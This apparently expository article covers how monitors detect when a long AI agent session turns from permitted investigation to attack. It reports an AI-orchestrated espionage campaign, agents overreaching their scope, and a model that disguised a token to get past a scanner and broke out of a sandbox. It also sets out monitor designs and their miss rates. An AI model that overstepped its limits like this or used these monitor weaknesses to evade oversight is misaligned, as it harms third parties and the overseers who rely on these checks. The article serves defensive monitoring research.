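# Detecting the turn from benign investigation to offensive action in long agent trajectories

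## When an agent's session turns from investigation to attack

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. Much of the work people give agents is investigation, such as finding out why a program fails, which machines run on a network, or what changed before an outage. An attacker starts with the same tools and often the same commands. An agent can therefore spend hours on ordinary engineering work and then begin to attack, and the format of its record does not mark where the change occurs. AI safety and computer security share the problem of detecting this change while the agent is still running, without stopping too much legitimate work.

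### Agents, sessions and monitors

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or send messages to other agents. Such a system runs in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes its next action, usually after some reasoning in text (the chain of thought). Software around the model executes the action and adds the output, such as log lines or an error message, to the model's input. The model then writes another action.

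A step is either one action and its result or a message from the user. A session is the ordered record of all the steps on one task, though research papers more often call it a trajectory. A prefix is the part of a session that exists so far, which is all that anyone watching live can see.

A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads an agent's steps and scores how suspicious they are. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes its usual input as a sequence of triples, each containing a tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the result. A per-step monitor judges each step with little or no earlier context, while a session-level monitor bases its judgement on many steps. A blocking monitor can stop an action before it runs, and an offline monitor reads the record afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,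 has a blocking monitor. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, a second model reviews the conversation before each action and blocks anything that goes beyond the task or targets infrastructure it does not recognise as trusted.

The older safeguard was to ask the user before each action. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, which makes them a weak safeguard. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that the user becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

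Most sessions are still short. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions, in which the user typically wrote four prompts and each prompt led to some ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred. But that study leaves out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the total and where long sessions are more likely. Even in interactive sessions, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work are growing. The 99.9th percentile in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a maker of code editors, where hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser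 and a code migration took more than three weeks. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) treated agents that act for hours, days or weeks as a class with its own safety problems, and work on that scale runs to thousands of steps.

Measurements of capability support the same conclusion, though people often misread them. A common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an error range of under two hours to over twenty. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described fast progress among public models in the abilities that matter for AI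 research. METR has cautioned that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own; models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do. For monitoring, the number of steps an agent takes matters more than either duration, and a time horizon does not measure it.

### Three ways a session can turn

A session's turn is its first step that is part of an attack rather than permitted work. Permitted work stays within the scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the task's owner has authorised. A session can leave its scope because the user intended this from the start, because a third party has hijacked the agent, or because the agent oversteps while trying to finish the task.

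In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators had Claude Code do 80 to 90% of the work. They split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, hid the purpose from the model, and told it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The agent first inspected the targets' systems and identified the most valuable databases. In later phases it tested vulnerabilities and collected passwords. Misuse of this sort has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted up to August 2026, includes cyber operations among its seven areas of harm.

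A hijacked agent, by contrast, has an honest user. An outsider has planted hostile instructions in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a tool's output. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. According to the description Willison quotes, Anthropic's blocking monitor also looks for actions that seem to come from "hostile content encountered in a file or web page".

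In cases of overreach, nobody wants an attack. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaving agents and describes many of them as "overeager". One uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations on a production database. OpenAI reports a more determined case, in which a model working on a problem noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation's own servers. When a scanner spotted an access token in the attempt and blocked it, the model disguised the token and tried again to get it through. Overreach can also go much further. In July 2026, OpenAI models that OpenAI (2026) described as "hyperfocused" on a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

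The three cases leave different evidence. A planner's purpose lies outside the session, and the record contains a cover story instead. A hijack leaves the planted text in the record, though the monitor may not be able to see what the agent read. An overreaching agent may write down what it is doing, but a monitor cannot rely on this. The model that disguised its token explained, both in comments to the user and in its chain of thought, that it meant to get around the scanner.

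The turn's position in the session also differs. A hijacked or overreaching agent does benign work before it turns, so its later actions can be compared with its earlier ones. In a planned attack, the first request may already be part of the attack, which leaves no benign work to use as a baseline.

### Why the early steps are poor evidence

An observation helps distinguish two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Reading a log, listing hosts, testing whether a server responds or opening a configuration file does little to distinguish investigation from attack. Engineers do these things when diagnosing a fault, and so do intruders learning about a system and penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to attack it and find its weak points. The tester differs from the intruder in having permission, which depends on an agreement between people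 and may not appear in any command.

A monitor that treated fixing code or operating software as a warning sign would flag much of agents' ordinary work. In Anthropic's sample, fixing broken code made up 26% of Claude Code sessions, and operating software (deploying, configuring and watching over it) made up another 17%. The latter share rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months of the study.

Agents need credentials for ordinary work as well as for attacks. In an Anthropic study, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped and turned to its user. The study also examined nearly a million individual tool calls from Anthropic's public API. One of the riskiest clusters involved backdoors disguised as legitimate features and designed to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were staged tests, but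 it could not confirm this. It saw each action without what came before or after, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

Investigators of the 2025 espionage campaign faced the same difficulty. "Each query looked legitimate in isolation," Anthropic's Klein told VentureBeat; the pattern appeared only when the queries were viewed together. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls this kind of harm *sequentially contextual*.

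A minor case at OpenAI shows how gradual the turn can be. A model noticed that an expected resource was missing and started to explore. It logged in to its owner's other computing environments, then tried and failed to enter some of other employees' environments. It had no good reason to do either. Looking for a missing resource is reasonable, and the attempts on colleagues' environments continued the same search with the same kind of command. OpenAI gives this as an example of the low-severity incidents that its new session-level monitor missed when the company replayed earlier misbehaviour.

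### A running example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An engineer asks an agent why a payment service times out. During the first 500 steps, the agent reads logs, lists hosts, tests connections and finds a password in a configuration file. At step 501, it uses that password on a system outside its task and continues working there for 100 more steps.

The turn comes at step 501, not when the agent found the password, since anyone reading that file while investigating the payment service would have seen the same line. The example leaves open why the agent went further. The engineer may have wanted it to, it may have followed an instruction planted in a log, or it may have been looking for the cause of the timeouts on the other system. The commands could be identical in all three cases.

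In this session, a simple per-step monitor flags 2% of the steps before the turn and 20% of the steps from the turn on.

The 2% is a false positive rate, the share of harmless steps that a monitor flags, and the 20% is recall, the share of attack steps that it flags. It is essential to specify that these figures are per step because the same terms also apply to whole sessions. If one flag is enough to mark a session as suspect, the false positive rate per session is the share of harmless sessions with at least one flag, and recall per session is the share of attack sessions with at least one flag. Both can be much higher than the rates per step, since a long session has hundreds of steps that the monitor could flag.

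Precision, the share of flags that are attacks, matters most to the person who has to answer the alarms. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that contain an attack, as well as on the 2% and the 20%. If a company runs many thousands of such investigations for every one that turns into an attack, most of the monitor's flags will be false alarms.

Unlike these measures, detection delay captures timing. It is the number of steps between the turn and the alarm, so an alarm at step 511 of the example has a delay of ten steps. An alarm at step 300 is a false alarm, even though the session later turns, because the agent had done nothing wrong by then. A per-session score would still count that alarm as a success. A detector can therefore have high per-session recall but very poor timing, and some of its apparent successes may be false alarms.

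A monitor for long sessions has to determine whether a session has turned from investigation to attack and, if so, when. While the agent is running, the monitor has only a prefix of the session to work from. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) frames the first question as whether the prefix has departed from the objective that the user delegated, so the standard of comparison is the task, not how odd any one step looks. The timing matters because responders need to know which changes to undo and which passwords to replace, and an estimate that falls too late leaves part of the intrusion unexamined.

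How strong the evidence must be depends on the action it is used to justify. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the record and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Even so, OpenAI has kept tuning the system since its deliberately cautious first version to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If the monitor paused the payment investigation by mistake, the engineer would have to check the record. Ending the session by mistake could throw away 500 steps of useful work, so it requires stronger evidence.

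## Marking the turn: attack stages, scope and authorisation

Security analysts divided intrusions into stages, such as scouting, entry and theft, long before anyone built an AI agent. These stages describe a known attack well, but they are much less useful for recognising that an attack is happening. This limits the obvious way of using them to detect the turn, which is to have a monitor wait for the agent to move past scouting.

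### How analysts divide an attack

The best-known scheme comes from Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) wrote about well-resourced groups whose campaigns last for years, and objected that incident response traditionally starts after an intrusion has succeeded. Their *kill chain* divides an intrusion into seven stages so that defenders can look for ways to stop it at each one. In the summary by NETSCOUT, a network security company, the intruder collects information about the target (reconnaissance), packs an exploit with a backdoor (weaponisation), gets the package to the victim by email, web or USB stick (delivery), uses a weakness to run code there (exploitation), installs malware (installation), opens a channel for remote control (command and control) and then does what the intrusion was for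 (actions on objectives).

Most of this chain describes how an outsider gets in, but an agent starts inside. Its owner has given it a shell, an account and permission to run code, so nothing in the payment-service example corresponds to delivery or installation. The example does include reconnaissance, but the engineer asked for it.

ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders have done in real attacks, covers the inside of a network in far more detail. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it. A *technique* is a way of doing something, such as scanning a range of addresses, and a *tactic* is the goal it serves. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the current version for company networks. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) had raised the number of tactics from 14 by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The table follows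 MITRE's order, and its right-hand column gives ordinary work that leaves a similar record.

| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Reading public documentation, checking which services answer |
| Resource Development | Establish resources for the operation | Setting up servers, accounts and test tools |
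| Initial Access | Get into the network | Logging in remotely |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Running scripts, which coding agents do constantly |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | Adding scheduled jobs and service accounts |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Using administrator rights for a repair |
| Stealth | Hide, and pass for normal behaviour | Very little, perhaps deleting temporary files |
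| Defense Impairment | Break security tools | Switching off a faulty filter during a test |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Opening a configuration file that holds a password |
| Discovery | Work out the environment | Listing hosts, reading logs, testing connections |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment | Logging in from one server to another |
| Collection | Gather data of interest | Copying logs or records for diagnosis |
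| Command and Control | Control compromised systems | Remote administration |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | Uploading backups or crash reports |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy | Restarting services, deleting old data |

The Discovery tactic overlaps almost completely with ordinary engineering work. Apart from the password, the first 500 steps of the payment investigation would all count as Discovery. Stealth has the fewest innocent counterparts. The OpenAI model was using Stealth when it disguised an access token to get it past a scanner. The other tactics fall between these two.

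Using tactics to find the turn is also circular. A tactic is an adversary's reason for acting, and an analyst cannot read that reason from a command alone. To label "list the hosts" as Discovery, in MITRE's sense, the analyst has to assume an adversary first. MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* include work on this difficulty, which concerns what they call ambiguous techniques, where the analyst needs context to gain any confidence.

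MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), one of two further schemes that adapt the stages to AI, is a companion to ATT&CK that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Of its 16 tactics, 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access (getting some degree of access to a model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on the model, for instance by poisoning it). MITRE added Lateral Movement to ATLAS in October 2025, noting that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly hold more permissions than ordinary user accounts. ATLAS is therefore most useful for describing how someone captures an agent, while ATT&CK covers most of what the captured agent then does to a company's servers.

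The other scheme deals with prompt injection. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that planted instructions now behave like malware, and they divide the attack into seven stages: initial access (the injection itself), privilege escalation (getting the model past its safety training), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Reconnaissance comes third because it happens from inside, when the planted instructions make the model examine what it can reach. Brodt and colleagues do not treat the order as fixed, and they say that attackers may skip or merge stages.

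The paper checks the scheme against 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The abstract says at least 21 of them pass through four or more stages, but the introduction says at least fifteen. The finding that matters more for monitoring is that only one of the 36 is marked as including reconnaissance. Attackers usually know which application they are targeting and plan the later steps in advance, so they have nothing to scout. Most hijackings therefore lack the suspicious investigation that a monitor might be designed to look for before an attack, and any investigation in such a session is probably the user's own.

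### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic divides the September 2025 espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 into six phases. In the first, a person gave Claude a target and the cover story about defensive testing. To the provider, this could have looked like the start of a legitimate security engagement. Claude then catalogued the targets' systems, login methods and possible weak points, partly through an automated browser. In one network the group breached, it mapped internal services across several address ranges. Without the targets' names, these requests would look like an inventory.

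The third phase was openly offensive, since Claude wrote and tested attack code for the weaknesses it had found. But penetration testers ask for the same work, and the operators had said they were penetration testers. Their tools did not distinguish them from real testers either, because they relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar programs that testers use.

In the fourth phase, Claude extracted credentials from configurations and tried them on internal databases and other systems. In the fifth, it queried databases, sorted the results by intelligence value and, in the example Anthropic gives, created a backdoor account. For the last phase, documentation, Claude kept structured notes on services, credentials and progress, which allowed the operators to resume work or hand it to another team. Writing notes is normally innocent, but these notes described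 the entire attack. The operators' own software held the plan and passed Claude one task at a time.

According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so no single phase exposed the campaign. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which convinced investigators that the AI was doing the work rather than a person. That pace is poor evidence of malice, since a large legitimate migration can run just as fast. A handful of intrusions had succeeded, but Anthropic's report does not give the step, hour or phase at which detection happened, so outsiders cannot work out the detection delay.

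The operators required a person to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. A monitor based on attack stages would probably place the turn at one of these approvals. All of them come too late, because Claude's scans in the second phase were already part of an attack on organisations that had not agreed to any of it.

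Counting attack stages works little better than waiting for a late stage. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse onto ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet its 30 techniques across 13 tactics made it comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across the sample, breadth of technique correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27). Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out for using an agent to chain techniques together, a behaviour for which ATT&CK has no entry.

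Lateral Movement was the most informative tactic. The 54 accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Anthropic had already banned every account in the sample, so the comparison is only among attackers. It doesn't show whether a monitor could use lateral movement to tell attackers from legitimate administrators, who also move between servers routinely.

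### Scope and authorisation

A contracted penetration test can pass through every stage that GTG-1002 did, with the same tools, and contain no turn. Stage alone therefore cannot define the turn, and the definition must also include whether each step falls within the authorised scope. Scope largely determines whether the activity is an attack and, if it is, stage measures how far it has got.

An action's attack stage does not determine whether it is within scope. A tester who copies a client's database under contract is at a late stage but within scope, while an agent that lists the hosts of a company that has not authorised it is at an early stage but outside scope. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were doing a kind of work that their hacking test called for, but on systems the test did not cover.

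An authorisation has to come from somebody entitled to give it for the system concerned. GTG-1002's operators owned the task, in that they wrote the prompts, and they authorised everything Claude did, but their permission was invalid because the systems belonged to other people. A monitor that reads only the session may have no way to check whether the operator has that entitlement. One answer is to check it outside the session. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now sends higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do through a verification programme, so that defensive practitioners can carry on with it.

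Another advantage of defining the turn by scope is that nobody needs to establish what the agent intended. An agent that overreaches only to stop the timeouts and a hijacked agent that follows planted text have both turned at step 501 if that is the first step outside the engineer's authorisation. The disadvantage is that the limits of scope can be unclear, as a few cases will show.

**A password that the agent reads but does not use.** ATT&CK treats finding credentials in files and using valid accounts separately, and MITRE lists both for GTG-1002. Likewise, finding the password in the payment example was not the turn. It would be if the agent searched file after file for passwords that the diagnosis did not need, because that action is out of scope even though the systems are in scope. In either case, the monitor should record that the agent found a password, because this affects how a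 later login should be interpreted. The record should rely on tool results rather than the agent's own account, since Claude sometimes claimed during the GTG-1002 campaign to have obtained credentials that did not work.

Suppose the engineer authorised one range of addresses and the agent also scans the neighbouring range. The scan is a violation, but whether it is the turn depends on what the agent does next. If the agent notices and returns to the authorised range, most owners would call the scan a mistake. If it logs in to a machine it found through the scan, the scan was the first step of the attack and marks the turn. A live monitor can only report the violation, because the steps that would settle the question have not happened yet. This complicates measuring detection, since an alarm at the scan is either a false alarm or a detection with no delay, depending on steps the monitor had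 not seen. Test sets such as StepShield, which labels the point where each session diverges, have to choose how to label such cases.

The owner has probably not stated the scope in most cases. "Find out why the payment service times out" names a service but doesn't specify what else the agent may inspect. The service may depend on a database that the engineer fully expects the agent to inspect. Valid credentials don't settle whether access is authorised, because they establish only that the login details were correct. In 2011, an intruder entered Lockheed Martin's network with valid credentials. "We thought at first it was a new person in the department," the company's director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013).

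A sensible default might let the agent read whatever the service depends on, but not use a password that belongs to something else. For cases in between, the agent or the monitor can ask the engineer, and recording the answer makes the next decision easier. A monitor that has to infer an unstated scope should treat its inference as uncertain, which is a reason to use probabilities instead of a list of permitted machines.

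### Tracking the stage with a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of states that can't be observed directly, is a standard way to infer the stage of a session from what can be observed. *Applications of Hidden Markov Models to Detecting Multi-Stage Network Attacks*, a 2003 conference paper, applied the method to intrusions that unfold over a long period and in which the attacker can swap one action for another within a step.

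A hidden Markov model has hidden states and two tables of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another at each step, and observation probabilities give the chance of seeing each kind of event in each state. In *Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues (2018) let each state stand for one stage of a known attack and used alerts from an intrusion detection system as the observations. Their model moves only forward, except when an alert unrelated to the attack sends it back to the first and least serious state.

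The *forward update* revises the probabilities of the states after each observation. If p(i) is the current probability of state i, a(i, j) the transition probability from i to j, and b(j, o) the probability of observation o in state j, then the new probability of state j is

p′(j) = b(j, o) × Σᵢ p(i) × a(i, j), divided by the total over all states.

The sum predicts where the session has moved, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the monitor's observation. The division makes the results add up to one.

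For the payment investigation, take three states: permitted investigation, entry into a system outside the task, and operation on that system. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. At each step, an investigation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming an entry, so that about six in a thousand sessions of 600 steps would turn. From entry the session stays or moves on to operation with equal probability, and operation does not end. The observations combine the kind of action with its scope:

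| State | Work on the task's systems | Login elsewhere with a found password | Other work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Entry | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Operation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the monitor assigns probability 1 to investigation after step 500, then records the login at step 501. The weight for investigation is 0.99999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the weight for entry is 0.00001 × 0.5, or 0.000005. Dividing the entry weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.5% that the session has turned. This probability is low, even though the login is 500 times as likely in an entry as in an investigation, because turns are so rare.

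In the next steps, the agent works on the other system. The probability of a turn rises to 19% at step 502, 94% at step 503 and 99.9% at step 504. A monitor that raises the alarm at 90% would do so two steps late.

If scope is removed from the observations, the monitor records a login but not whose system it is, and logins occur in, say, one in fifty steps of ordinary investigation. The login at step 501 then brings the probability to about 0.025%. Afterwards the agent reads files and lists processes, as it did before the login, and these steps barely change the figure. The states and transition probabilities are the same as before, so nearly all the power of the first version came from knowing which systems were in scope.

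However, the model assumes that observations are independent given the state. If the engineer meant to include the second system but nobody told the monitor, every permitted step there would count as new evidence of an attack, and the probability would climb to 94% just as quickly. Four such steps would all stem from one mistake about scope, so they would not be four separate grounds for suspicion. A more careful model would include a state for "permitted work on a system missing from the list".

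Estimating the probabilities also requires data. Shawly and colleagues derive them from recorded alerts of similar attacks, and had to alter timestamps and addresses in an old dataset to get examples of several attacks at once. Chadza, Kyriakopoulos and Lambotharan (2020), in *Analysis of hidden Markov model learning algorithms*, call finding good training parameters "a formidable challenge" even for network attacks, for which there are decades of records.

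### HOLMES and the administrators

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) links low-level events into stages without a Markov model. It starts from an operating system's audit logs, which record every program start, file access and network connection. It joins these events into a *provenance graph*, in which each link shows that one program, file or connection influenced another. Rules then pick out events that match ATT&CK-style techniques and assign them to seven stages, from initial compromise to cleaning up traces.

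Most of the rules have prerequisites. For example, reading a sensitive file counts as internal reconnaissance only if the program that reads it has a strong link to an earlier initial compromise. The detector judges the strength of a link by how many separate programs an attacker would have had to take over to control the whole path. It also drops matches that turned up regularly during harmless operation, unless more data is flowing than usual.

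Each stage then gets a severity, S, from 2 (low) to 10 (critical), or 1 if nothing happened in it. The threat score is a weighted product, S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇, with weights that rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. A lone critical event in the first stage scores about 13. An attack that began on a malicious website and went through five stages scored 1,163,881. Milajerdi and colleagues also tried sums and found that the product separated attacks from harmless activity best.

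The detector's test data covered 20 days of logs from seven machines, on which a professional team had carried out nine attacks for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Attacks made up less than 0.001% of the data. The detector reduced one five-day log of about three million events to 86 suspicious steps. The lowest-scoring attack reached 608 and the highest-scoring harmless activity 338, so any threshold between those scores would have separated attacks from harmless activity perfectly on this data, which was also used to choose the threshold.

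A two-week live trial followed, with a threshold of 1,378 fixed beforehand and no knowledge of the attackers' plans. It produced some false alarms but no observed missed attacks, and a further two weeks of purely harmless activity produced no false alarms. This was a strong result for its time, though the new threshold would have missed the earlier attack that scored 608. That attack was incomplete and did no damage, so missing it would be forgivable in a review of past logs. But a monitor meant to catch the turn early has to detect attacks while they are still incomplete, which is when a score that multiplies as stages accumulate is bound to be least certain.

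System administrators triggered the false alarms by logging in remotely from addresses that the detector treated as untrusted. It then added up the severity of everything they did. The detector had followed the stages correctly but had no information about authorisation. Milajerdi and colleagues propose exempting programs that people start after a proper login. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also exempt an intruder with a stolen password, like the one Lockheed Martin mistook for a new colleague.

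The same problem is worse with an agent. HOLMES assumes that the attack originates outside the organisation, and nearly all its later stages depend on a link to the initial compromise. In the payment example, the agent was running on the engineer's authority all along, so there may be no initial compromise for the rules to link step 501 to. If the agent had instead read a web page from an unknown address, which the rules count as a mild form of initial compromise, they could link much of its later work to that page, whether or not that work was harmful.

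*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) also builds a provenance graph from system events, but uses a language model instead of handwritten rules to assign ATT&CK techniques. But the graph reconstructs the attacker's session, so the paper addresses what an attacker did more than whether there was an attacker.

For agents, *AGATE* (2026) comes closer to filling this gap. It examines attacks that spread harm over ordinary operations, such as reading a file, editing a configuration and forwarding a message, and draws on 153 records of such chains. The paper argues that authorisation and source information should be carried from one operation to the next. In the payment example, a note attached to the password would record which file it came from and the task for which the agent was allowed to open that file. At step 501, the monitor could compare this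 note with the system on which the agent was about to use the password. The software around the model is the natural place for this check, since every action the model proposes passes through it before reaching the machine. However, this software does not capture everything that happens afterwards, because a command can start other programs or prompt a remote service to act, with effects that the software may not detect.

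## Scoring each step on its own

The simplest monitor sits in the software around the model and judges each proposed action on its own, just before execution. It keeps no running total of suspicion. At step 501 of the payment investigation, it would only have to decide whether to allow this login.

A per-step monitor's designers choose what input it receives, how it scores that input, what score triggers a flag, and what happens after a flag. The input may be the command alone, or the command with the user's request and part of the earlier session. A monitor that also waits for the tool's result has more evidence, but by then the action has already run.

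### Rules, guard models, judges and probes

A pattern rule compares the text of a command with a list of forbidden or permitted patterns. It takes very little compute and always gives the same answer for the same command, but its accuracy depends on the list. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that the coverage and precision of published rule sets for tool calls depend on the policy the user supplies, and users often supply a loose one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI permitted every command beginning with "python", which allows anything a Python script can do.

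A guard model is a language model, usually a small one, fine-tuned to return a safety verdict. Many were trained on harmful text, not harmful actions. According to *AgentTrust*, one such model, Llama Guard, gives a verdict on a command that deletes a whole disk that depends on the surrounding text, even though what matters is that the deletion can't be undone. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a guard model on pairs of sessions that differ only in the action at the risky step. On two benchmarks, this model cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' performance on their intended tasks fell by 2.8 points.

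A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. The one in *SafeHarness* (2026) receives the tool's name, its arguments and up to 500 characters of context, and must answer SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. The software converts these answers into risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85, then allows the call, passes it to a slower check or blocks it. The designers assigned these scores themselves, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such calls are attacks. When a history is available, the software also gives the judge the last five steps, which would help at step 501 only if the agent had found the password in one of those steps.

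Judges can also fail to give a usable answer. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured verdict on 160 operations, and in repeated runs it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of them. The software blocked the operation each time, so anyone counting only prevented attacks would have mistaken these failures for detections.

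Some designs have a second agent do the checking. GuardAgent, for example, turns a written safety request into code that checks the first agent's actions (*guardscope*, 2026). Checking agents can be slow. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that one of them, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check as a guard model and did substantially worse on general tool use.

Probes are the cheapest way to use a model's own knowledge. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored prompts, not an agent's actions, but their work shows clearly how to set a threshold. They chose the threshold τ that minimises

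E(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ is the weight of that error. A false positive on ordinary traffic has weight 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. These weights suit a product whose users rarely ask about security. A company of penetration testers would want a much larger third weight.

The probe scores each token (a word or part of one), and something has to combine those scores into a verdict on the whole prompt. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000 tokens, so the choice mattered a great deal:

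| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Gradually escalating conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention-trained probe, highest token scores | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Probe averaging over ten-token windows, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

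Averaging token scores hides a short attack among harmless text. Taking the highest score finds the attack but also raises many false alarms, since any one of a million tokens can cause one. The same choice arises when combining the scores of steps in a long session.

Probes and judges also work well together. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's verdict in clear cases and sent only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars are wide.

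### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the blocking monitor in the company's coding agent. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

The user's rules apply to each action first, and can allow it, forbid it or require the agent to ask the user. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory then run without review. A second model, the classifier, reviews the remaining actions, which are mostly shell commands and network requests.

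The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups such as file reads. The software removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

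Auto mode's classifier evaluates one pending action at a time and carries no suspicion score over to the next. It is not strictly a per-step monitor, though, because its input includes earlier commands.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only if it flags the action does the second stage reread the same material and reason before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

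| Test data | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives but also lets through some attacks that the first caught. The 17% amounts to about nine misses, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. The rates describe an older version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6; the default is now Sonnet 5.

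Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt midway through. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than a tired human does, but 11% still got through.

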